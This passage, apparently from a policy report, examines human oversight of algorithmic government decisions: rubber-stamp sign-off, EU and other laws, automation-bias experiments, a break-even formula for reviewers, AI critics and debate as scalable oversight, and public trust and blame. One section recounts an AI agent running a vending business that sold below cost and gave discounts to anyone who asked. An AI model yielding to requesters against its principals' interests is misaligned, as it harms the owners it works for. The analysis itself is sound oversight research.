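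An overseer's signature can help a government department avoid legal restrictions even if it does nothing for the person affected by the decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, observes that, at least by the letter of laws restricting solely automated decisions, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restrictions, so organisations have an incentive to add a rubber stamp. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, see the same incentive in a since-withdrawn proposal for an EU directive on AI liability, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. They define humanwashing as reassuring the public with the phrase "human in the loop" when there is no evidence that the human has any effect.

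Data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole by interpretation. A working party of European authorities advised in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner said in 2020 that a decision still falls under Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. If this interpretation is right, the batch of two hundred refusals that Ms Hall signed without opening was solely automated, and the claimants keep their rights.

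The refusal for which she carefully read a half-page summary is much harder to classify. The EDPS points out that a recommendation system selects data and draws inferences from them before it suggests anything. It adds that an official who accepts a suggestion mainly because a machine made it has in effect let the machine decide. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS therefore proposes a *presumption of automation*, under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and arrange effective oversight. If courts adopted a similar presumption under Article 22, the department would have to show that Ms Hall's part was real. That seems fairer than asking the man to show that it wasn't, because only the department knows how long she had the file open.

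How often officials agree with a system doesn't by itself show whether they are reviewing its decisions properly. According to Green, both the working party and the Information Commissioner warned that decisions should count as solely automated if humans agree with the system too often. But if a system gets 2% of refusals wrong, a perfect reviewer of a thousand refusals would reverse twenty and agree with the other 980, which looks almost the same as signing everything unread. If her managers demanded a hundred reversals to prove that she was independent, at least eighty would be mistakes. Rechecking a sample of her decisions to see whether she reversed the right ones would be more informative.

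Many countries have followed the EU. Green lists Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among those that ban solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give people certain protections. Canada's federal government and Washington State require more of the human, at least as written. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how each rule would treat Ms Hall's unopened batch.

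| Rule | What it requires of a human | The unopened batch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, AI Act | Nothing in each case, though overseers must be able to override and stop the system | Not a breach in itself, but a sign that oversight may not be effective |
| Article 22, GDPR | According to regulators, a part in the decision that is more than a token gesture | Solely automated, so the restrictions apply |
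| Canada's directive on federal decisions with a high impact | Intervention at specific points, and a final decision "made by a human" | Depends on whether signing counts as making the decision |
| Washington State's law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions | Would fail if the law covered benefits |

The Canadian rule comes closest to requiring sign-off. Its wording matters because an official can complete a decision without making up her mind about anything. The rule protects the claimant very little if the official's signature is enough, but if she must reach her own conclusion, someone needs a way to check whether she did.

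The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program whose method is secret. The court held that judges could use such scores if they kept their discretion and the scores came with a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may not change any.

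The court's question is still worth asking a signatory. The judge knew the case and could plausibly say what he would have done without COMPAS. Ms Hall could not say the same about her score, because she never opened the file. After three years of reading only summaries, she might not be able to answer even if she tried.

### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they required of the human. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen required that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer must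 be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system's advice.

He first finds that little evidence supports these policies. Most of the experiments he reviews suggest that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, even when they are free to overrule it. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, which is a particular problem for Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of the bias.

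His second finding is that lawmakers who believe a human will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and that its managers can blame the human when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were careless. But the chief and the suppliers had given them a tool so inaccurate that human review was hardly a safeguard, since investigators would have had to reject 96 of every 100 matches.

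Green adds that the second problem would remain even if reviewers were excellent, because good reviewers would make an unjust system look respectable. This argument is persuasive for systems that would be wrong even if they were perfectly accurate, as he believes police facial recognition would be. It is less persuasive for benefits, because if officials caught most wrongful refusals, the scoring system would deserve some of that respectability.

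He also uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which limits how far his evidence applies to Article 14. This definition covers Ms Hall reviewing a file, but not a director who studies a month of error rates and switches the system off. The case against individual review is therefore not automatically a case against giving someone the authority to stop the system.

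### Approval before a system is used

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the main decision to when an agency wants to adopt an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify its plan in writing. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. A trustworthy algorithm could handle most of the decision-making where little discretion is needed, and too much human involvement there might make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In mixed cases, humans should normally decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

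If the plan relies on human reviewers, the agency must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests testing the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use it. After adoption, the agency would keep recording when officials overrule the system. Before sending out any refusals, Ms Hall's department would have to establish how many wrong scores its caseworkers catch in a twenty-second review, which is probably few.

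In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the written case. Green's model for cities is a 2018 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For American federal agencies, he suggests the usual procedure of publishing a proposal, inviting comments and responding to them. The leaders who made the case would then find it harder to blame a caseworker.

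The obvious difficulty is that public approval is slow. One American air-quality number took three years to change, partly because comments were invited, and a supplier may update an AI system several times a year. If every update needs approval, the department will be running old software, and if none does, it will end up running a system the public never approved. Green's continuous monitoring would help, but somebody would still have to decide which changes are large enough to send back to the council. Even so, a slow public decision about a system that refuses thousands of people seems better than thousands of quick private decisions that nobody has tested.

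### Agents without a reviewer

Article 14 suits a system that gives a person an answer to consider. An *AI agent* pursues a goal through a long series of actions, with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight duties are ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without humans. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. By the end of the month Claude had lost money, having sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. A person with the power to override each sale might have seen nothing wrong with any particular discount, but someone reading the accounts would have noticed the pattern.

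Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO". The business did much better than before in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The test in one office poorly predicted how the system would behave among different people.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act assumes that regulators can draw a clear boundary around a system when it enters use, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that distinct people have distinct responsibilities for it. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for agents. Article 14 requires the provider to identify suitable oversight measures before it supplies the system. A company that sells a general office agent cannot easily do this for a benefits department that will connect the agent to its claims records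 a year later.

The agent may also fall outside the high-risk category, in which case Article 14 does not apply. Suppose Ms Hall asks an ordinary office assistant to summarise medical files and draft her letters. Its maker never intended it to decide benefit claims, but she is using it for something very close to that. The IAPP advises that classification depends on both a system's intended purpose and how an organisation deploys it, and that organisations should write down their reasons. A department can do this only if it knows how its caseworkers use the assistant.

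Liability for mistakes is a related problem. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks. The committee thinks responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm, and it wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government has two months to respond.

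An official who reviews a machine's decisions is at the end of this chain. The supplier's contract can pass the risk to the department, and the department can point to her signature. Requiring her review to be "meaningful" would improve her position only if it also gave her more time or better information. The committee is also concerned with the right to an effective remedy, and notes that people are often unaware that AI has affected them. If the man could claim against whoever was best able to prevent the error, he would not need to find out whether Ms Hall had read his file.

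## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Lawmakers who require an official to review a machine's decisions before they reach claimants assume that the official will catch some of the machine's mistakes and leave nearly all of its correct decisions alone. Experiments can test both assumptions because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong.

The subject is older than modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in aviation and similar monitoring work acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual names for these mistakes, errors of commission and errors of omission. Ms Hall would make an error of commission if she refused a claim because the score was low, even though the file contradicted the score. She would make an error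 of omission if she missed the doctor's letter because the software hadn't pointed it out.

### Police officers, recruiters and bankers

Officials follow software selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others went against it, and some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the ones that matched their intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust.

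This helps when an officer's intuition is sound and the machine is wrong, because she is likely to notice. But she will let through any error she would have made herself. If Ms Hall suspects that most people with back pain are exaggerating, she is a poor safeguard against a system that has learned the same bias from past decisions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They trained prediction models on the results. Then they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of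 these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals received no advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

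The warning did not make the professionals less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. They had tended to favour women without advice. This tendency disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. But they did not follow the models especially closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and those who had a model earned no more than those who had none.

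The pay scheme makes the result harder to interpret. The generic model was the better predictor, at least on the data used to build it, so the experiment rewarded people for following advice that the law might forbid. Real employers can create the same conflict, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

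Earlier research that Gaudeul and colleagues cite also found that people relied on AI selectively. In one pair of experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They showed no general bias towards automation, but they tended to adopt a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

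### When review lowers the number of errors

A reviewer who can change decisions can repair wrong ones and spoil correct ones. Whether she improves the total depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision
- *f* is the chance that she spoils a correct one

Out of all decisions, she repairs e × d and spoils (1 − e) × f. The error rate after review is e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f, which is lower than the machine's own rate only if

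e × d > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose that Ms Hall corrects 30% of the wrong decisions she sees and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. These assumed figures make her a fairly careful reviewer. The table shows how her review affects a million decisions by two different machines.

| | Machine wrong in 5% of cases | Machine wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50,000 | 5,000 |
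| Errors she repairs | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Errors after review | 44,500 | 13,450 |

The reviewer removes about a tenth of the errors when she checks the worse machine. When she checks the better one, she corrects 0.15% of all decisions but changes about 1% from right to wrong, so the number of errors more than doubles. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better machine makes fewer mistakes that she can correct and slightly more correct decisions that she can wrongly change.

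Rearranging the inequality shows that review lowers the number of errors only if e is greater than f ÷ (d + f). This break-even point is about 3.2% for Ms Hall. A department that buys a more accurate system therefore needs a better reviewer if review is still to reduce errors. When the machine is wrong in 0.5% of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error adds more errors than she removes if she spoils more than one in 199 correct decisions.

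The department could also give her fewer files. Suppose it can identify the 5% of cases that contain half of the better machine's errors. In those 50,000 files the machine is wrong 5% of the time, which is above her break-even point. She would correct 750 errors and spoil 475 correct decisions, a small improvement for a twentieth of the work. This depends on knowing where the machine is likely to be wrong. If the files are chosen by the machine's own confidence, and it is most confident when it is wrong, she would get the wrong files.

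Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If Ms Hall reviews only refusals, the machine's errors are wrongful refusals, which deny people a benefit they need, and hers are wrongful awards, which pay people who could work. With the better machine, she would prevent 1,500 wrongful refusals per million and cause 9,950 wrongful awards. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a wrongful award. Many people would accept that ratio for a man with no other income, though a finance minister might not. But the harm of wrongful refusals doesn't justify her review if she notices wrong dates and misses the claimants who are unfit to work.

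### Reviewing a language model

More recent experiments give some idea of *d* and *f* when the adviser is a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains it as accepting AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

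In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those working alone answered 45.8% correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when ChatGPT was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident than those working alone, by about twelve points on a hundred-point scale.

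One further experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Another paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often participants who consulted the assistant rejected its answers. Shaw and Nave do not report the last column, which applies the break-even formula to those rates.

| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | Machine error rate above which review helps |
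|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 44% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 54% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

These break-even points are far above any error rate that people would accept in a benefits system. They are also somewhat generous to the reviewers, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. But people who already knew the answer may not have opened the chat, so the sample could contain too many who needed help. The row for 30 seconds needs particular care because, although time pressure clearly lowered accuracy, its effect on how selectively people followed the advice was not statistically significant.

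Pay and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers and also made them more willing to accept correct ones. The inequality requires both effects. The assistant's mistakes still did harm, however. People with pay and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles they faced without the assistant, but 45.5% of those on which it was set to give a wrong answer.

Money may have contributed little to this improvement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online crowdworkers to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether correcting a suggestion required extra work, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. The bonus had no consistent effect. If the same is true of chatbots, the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third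 experiment probably mattered more than the money, though their design cannot separate the two. Ms Hall gets hardly any feedback. She might learn that a refusal was wrong when a tribunal reverses it a year later, and she never hears about the claimants who gave up. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained about a lack of feedback.

The extra work had a clearer effect. When correcting a suggestion took more work than accepting it, workers corrected less and let more mistakes through. Many offices have this arrangement. If Ms Hall must write a paragraph to overturn the system's decision but can agree with one click, the form encourages her to agree. A department could remove the difference by requiring a short reason for either choice, although this would also slow down the many correct decisions.

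Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic characteristics. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. It would be risky to conclude that departments should hire sceptics, because a reviewer who rejects one good decision in fifty can improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of an excellent one.

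Reviewers sometimes have a third choice, which is to admit that they cannot tell. In the benefits office, this might mean sending the man for a medical examination. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. But the experiment used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it does not show how people behave with a system that is usually right.

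Reliance may also grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures in this account. If the effect is large, *d* will fall as a good system builds a good record, and a test of reviewers in their first week will overstate what they catch in their third year.

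There are far fewer experiments on officials who check AI drafts. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment on two kinds of public-sector work, finding information in complex documents and analysing data. It concludes that generative AI has benefits but that staff will need to work with it rather than use its outputs verbatim. Some participants wanted more training and felt a need for greater trust in the outputs. Their position was easier than Ms Hall's because they were using AI for their own work and could discard its answer without overturning a recommended decision.

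### Explanations and first opinions

Giving reviewers explanations of the system has had mixed results. Explanations did not increase the Dutch officers' trust. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Walter (2023) cites an earlier online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations, and argues that governments should use human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm.

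An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. Spatola draws the same conclusion from work at Stanford, and adds that people need a reason to make the effort.

A department can design a system to meet this condition. Suppose the system tells Ms Hall that the man can sit for an hour and cites page 212 of his medical records. She can open that page in a few seconds and find that it describes a different patient. If the system instead gives her a list of forty factors with numerical weights, she would have to know a great deal about the model to find anything wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the applicants' grades came with a breakdown by age, income and other characteristics, and the professionals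 still followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. But everyone who received advice also saw a breakdown, so we cannot tell from the study whether the breakdown helped.

Easily checked explanations protect better against errors of commission than errors of omission. A reviewer who turns to page 212 can check what the system cited, but won't learn from that page that the system ignored the doctor's letter on page 90.

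Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, because it makes people think at a point where they would otherwise defer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. It would give Ms Hall a chance of finding the doctor's letter if she reads the original records rather than the system's summary.

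Deciding first means she has to read every file properly, and a department that paid for the extra staff would have little reason to buy the system, except as a second opinion. It could also increase *f*, because once she has written "unable to work", she may defend her view against a machine that is right, much as the police officers preferred recommendations that confirmed their own views. Any trial of the method should therefore count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch.

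In a cheaper version, Ms Hall would decide fifty randomly chosen files a month using the original records, and someone else would investigate each case where she and the system disagreed. This would keep her in practice and help the department estimate the system's error rate.

### Using one AI system to judge another

If the machine's work is too difficult for Ms Hall to judge alone, a second machine might help her. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. An AI critic would read the refusal and list possible mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems would argue for opposite answers and Ms Hall would choose between them. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If they are right, a judge could choose correctly between answers that she could not have produced herself.

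Tests of this kind of help have to compare the assisted judge with an unassisted one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) does this in one of its two studies. Participants received long answers written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could check them by searching online. One group also received structured guidance from the same model on how to research the claims in the answers. The paper identifies confirmation bias as a challenge for this kind of oversight. A person who thinks an answer is probably right tends to look for evidence that supports it.

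A model that overlooked a fact when writing an answer may overlook it again when suggesting what reviewers should check. Its guidance could still help them catch careless inventions, because a search will often show that a cited report does not exist. It is less likely to help them catch an assumption that the model makes every time.

A critic from a different supplier would be more independent, but the inequality shows how it could also do harm. Suppose it objects to every file, and Ms Hall, who cannot tell good objections from bad ones, becomes twice as likely to overturn any decision. She now corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions. Her break-even point is still 3.2%, because *d* and *f* have risen in proportion. With the machine that makes 5,000 errors per million, she would repair 3,000 of them and spoil 19,900 correct decisions, leaving 21,900 errors where there were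 13,450 without the critic. A useful critic has to raise *d* much more than *f*. A department therefore needs to know how many extra correct decisions people spoil with a critic's help, as well as how many extra errors they catch.

The critic may also defer to its tools. *Trusting the Tool* studies language models as reviewers that audit software for security weaknesses with the help of a conventional code scanner. It reports that the models defer unevenly to the scanner's evidence. It also tests remedies modelled on those for people, including independent verification and making the model commit to a judgment before it sees the scanner's result. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI evidently doesn't remove the problem of misplaced trust, although engineers can test a model on thousands of cases overnight and change its instructions if it does badly.

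### From the laboratory to the benefits office

A career official could do better at catching errors than the crowdworkers in these experiments. Most participants spent a few minutes on puzzles or tables that meant nothing to them, whereas Ms Hall has decided claims for years, and her decisions have serious consequences for claimants. She may remember how a particular hospital words its reports, or notice that the system has begun to refuse an unusual number of people with one condition. The Parliament Magazine, although pessimistic about oversight in general, mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

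Reviewers could also do worse at work than in a short experiment, where no manager asks why their output has dropped. Spatola argues that productivity targets, lack of time and approval from superiors make it rational to rely on the machine. His research also suggests that people get worse at detecting errors as they adapt to highly automated work.

In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts from psychology and computer science had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or just under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's characteristic weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were small and were meant to collect ideas for better screens, so they cannot show which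 method catches the most errors. But they suggest that competent people dislike the job that many oversight rules would give them.

Laboratory experiments also contain far more errors than a good public system would. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong on about half of the puzzles. If a benefits system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a researcher would have to watch officials review 20,000 real files to see how they handled a hundred errors. Planting known errors among the files would be quicker, but officials who meet a mistake every ten minutes will probably trust the system less than those who meet one a month. Both *d* and *f* could fall when errors are rare, and their ratio could move in either direction. A department would have to plant its test cases sparingly over a long period to find out.

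All of these methods need someone who knows the right answer. Researchers can imitate a very capable machine by giving novices a question that only specialists can answer and scoring the novices against the specialists. This measures how well a weaker judge handles questions that some humans can answer. If no specialist can follow the machine's reasoning or check its conclusion another way, researchers cannot tell which of the judge's changes fixed errors and which introduced them. They would have to wait for events to show which answer was right, which may take decades or never happen.

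## Surveys and vignette studies on trust and blame

The man refused by the benefits office sees Ms Hall's name at the bottom of the letter and may trust the decision more because of it, though he doesn't know how many errors she catches. If people trust a signature equally whether or not anyone read the file, a government can win their confidence without paying for a review. Researchers mostly study this with *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented decisions, giving each group of participants a different version and comparing the answers.

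### Two signatures or a debate

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 members of a German online panel about ways of setting the EU's annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. In one version, politicians drew up the budget, as they do now. In the other two, an AI system calculated the best distribution within a few hours, and these two versions differed in what happened next. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

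| What participants rated | Politicians only | AI, then signature | AI, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| The budget would achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| They accepted the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

The version with signatures did significantly worse than politicians alone on all four measures. The effects were small, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.25. The version with a debate did worse than politicians alone only on the measure of whether citizens had a say. Starke and Lünich conclude that people consider AI legitimate in policy-making as long as humans remain in the loop.

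They call the middle version a decision by AI alone, but the full wording, given in a footnote, also involves humans. The EU's Court of Auditors audited the AI's model and then presented it to the President of the Commission and the budget commissioner "for signature", after which the budget was ready. In the version with a debate, the Commission, the Council and the Parliament negotiated over the AI's proposal and changed it if necessary. The experiment therefore compared something close to ceremonial sign-off with a real power to amend. Participants were less willing to accept the budget that two senior officials had only signed.

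This is evidence against the worry that any signature will satisfy the public, but it doesn't show how much difference the two signatures made, because no group read about a budget that took effect without a signature. The debate also involved an elected parliament and national governments, so participants may have valued representation more than scrutiny. The panel members were unpaid volunteers, and about 59% had been through higher education, so they may not be typical of Germans.

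### How much the human does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied the human's contribution more directly. Their participants read about predictive policing, school admissions or the placement of refugees in towns. The decision-maker was a human alone, a machine alone, or a human with a machine's help. Some of those who read about a human with help learned that the machine's assessment was only additional information, while others learned that the human more often than not just relied on it.

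Participants rated the procedure fairest when the human used the machine's assessment as additional information, and least fair when the machine decided alone. So people discount a weak review when they are told it is weak, but they still prefer it to full automation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also write that people don't seem to care much whether a human does all the work or a machine does most of it. This indifference would benefit a department whose officials usually follow the score. However, the weak reviewer in the vignette sometimes departed from the machine's assessment, so even that review was not purely ceremonial.

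Beliefs about accuracy partly explained the ratings. This weakens the case for treating the public's preference as a reason for sign-off, because reviewers often make a good system's decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but the resulting decisions were less accurate. Because the participants made the adjustments themselves, the result shows that people like to keep a say of their own, and they may feel differently about giving one to an official.

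People may also value a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research for general readers, suggests that patients expect to be able to ask a doctor for an explanation, change her mind, or hold her accountable. Any of these expectations can be wrong. A doctor may be unable to explain the machine's plan and have no authority to change it, yet her patients may still trust it. In the benefits office, the man might decide not to appeal because he assumes that Ms Hall read his doctor's letter.

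### When people prefer the machine

The general preference for human involvement appears in several countries. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three UK studies in which people were sceptical of AI in government but unwilling to exclude it entirely. They thought it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. In Finland, *Algorithmic governance* compared 842 top-level public administrators with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens on child protection. Both human discretion and transparency about the algorithm made decisions seem more legitimate.

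But the preference depends on which human decision-maker people have in mind. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an American experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the city's officers were Black. They also cite a survey in which students considered an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee. In China, researchers asked people about quarantine decisions under the country's COVID-19 health code, focusing on cases where respondents were confident they had posed no risk. Respondents were less likely to call a decision reasonable if a human official had been involved than if the system had decided alone, even after the researchers controlled for trust in government.

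The Chinese result is particularly relevant to a man who has just lost his benefit, because he already believes the procedure has treated him wrongly. Most vignettes ask people to judge a procedure before they know how it will treat anyone. He might excuse a machine for missing the doctor's letter but not a person whose job was to read it. But the Chinese system was used for emergency control, and resentment of local officials may explain the result more than the loss itself does.

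In experiments on AI in public services, accuracy, transparency and a system of appeals all made people more willing to accept the AI, while human involvement did little to make up for a system's bad features. This suggests that a department could do more to win claimants' trust with a working appeals office than by putting Ms Hall's name on every letter.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to compare a careful review, a ceremonial one and no review at all while keeping everything else the same. A suitable design would give four groups the same refusal letter and different information about it:

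- The system decided, and nobody signed.
- An official signed, with no further details.
- An official signed after twenty seconds, without opening the file, and could not realistically have refused.
- An official signed after twenty minutes with the full file, and was free to refuse.

The second group matters most because its letter resembles the ones departments send. If it trusts the decision as much as the fourth group does, and the third group trusts it much less, people are assuming a careful review that may not have happened. The department then gains their trust by not mentioning the twenty seconds. If the third and fourth groups trust the decision equally, people value the signature itself, even without a careful review. If the first two groups give the same ratings, the signature doesn't increase trust and the worry goes away.

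Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It should also ask participants whether they would appeal, and half of the refusals it presents should be wrong, because unearned trust does the most harm if it persuades people with good cases not to appeal.

Even a clear result would measure only *perceived* legitimacy. Starke and Lünich's participants rated the same budget as less likely to achieve its goals when they read that an AI had prepared it, so their ratings were not a reliable guide to the budget itself. First reactions can also change, as people who initially like the efficiency of AI in government trust it much less once they learn about the risks of delegating to it. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to experience by having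 43 people use a self-service kiosk for official business, but nobody's income depended on the outcome.

### Blame for shared mistakes

When a signed decision turns out to be wrong, the official and the machine have usually both made a mistake. A 2020 paper by Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame for such shared mistakes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology and its manufacturers.

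This supports the idea of a moral crumple zone. If the public judges benefits decisions in the same way, a wrong refusal with Ms Hall's signature on it will damage her reputation more than the supplier's. That would give her a reason to be careful, but it would give the supplier less reason to improve the system than if nobody had signed. Overruling the machine doesn't protect her either if the machine was right, as Niu observed.

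Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice affects a doctor's liability. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Doctors faced less risk of liability if they accepted advice to give standard treatment, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment, and giving standard treatment instead, brought no similar protection.

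A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore lean towards agreeing with the AI. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer still advises doctors not to follow the AI when they strongly believe it is wrong, since overriding it could prevent harm. A later replication found the same pattern under a civil-law system and among physicians, who judged the doctor far more leniently than laypeople did. This is somewhat reassuring for Ms Hall, since other officials are more likely than a jury to judge her conduct.

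### The price of disagreeing

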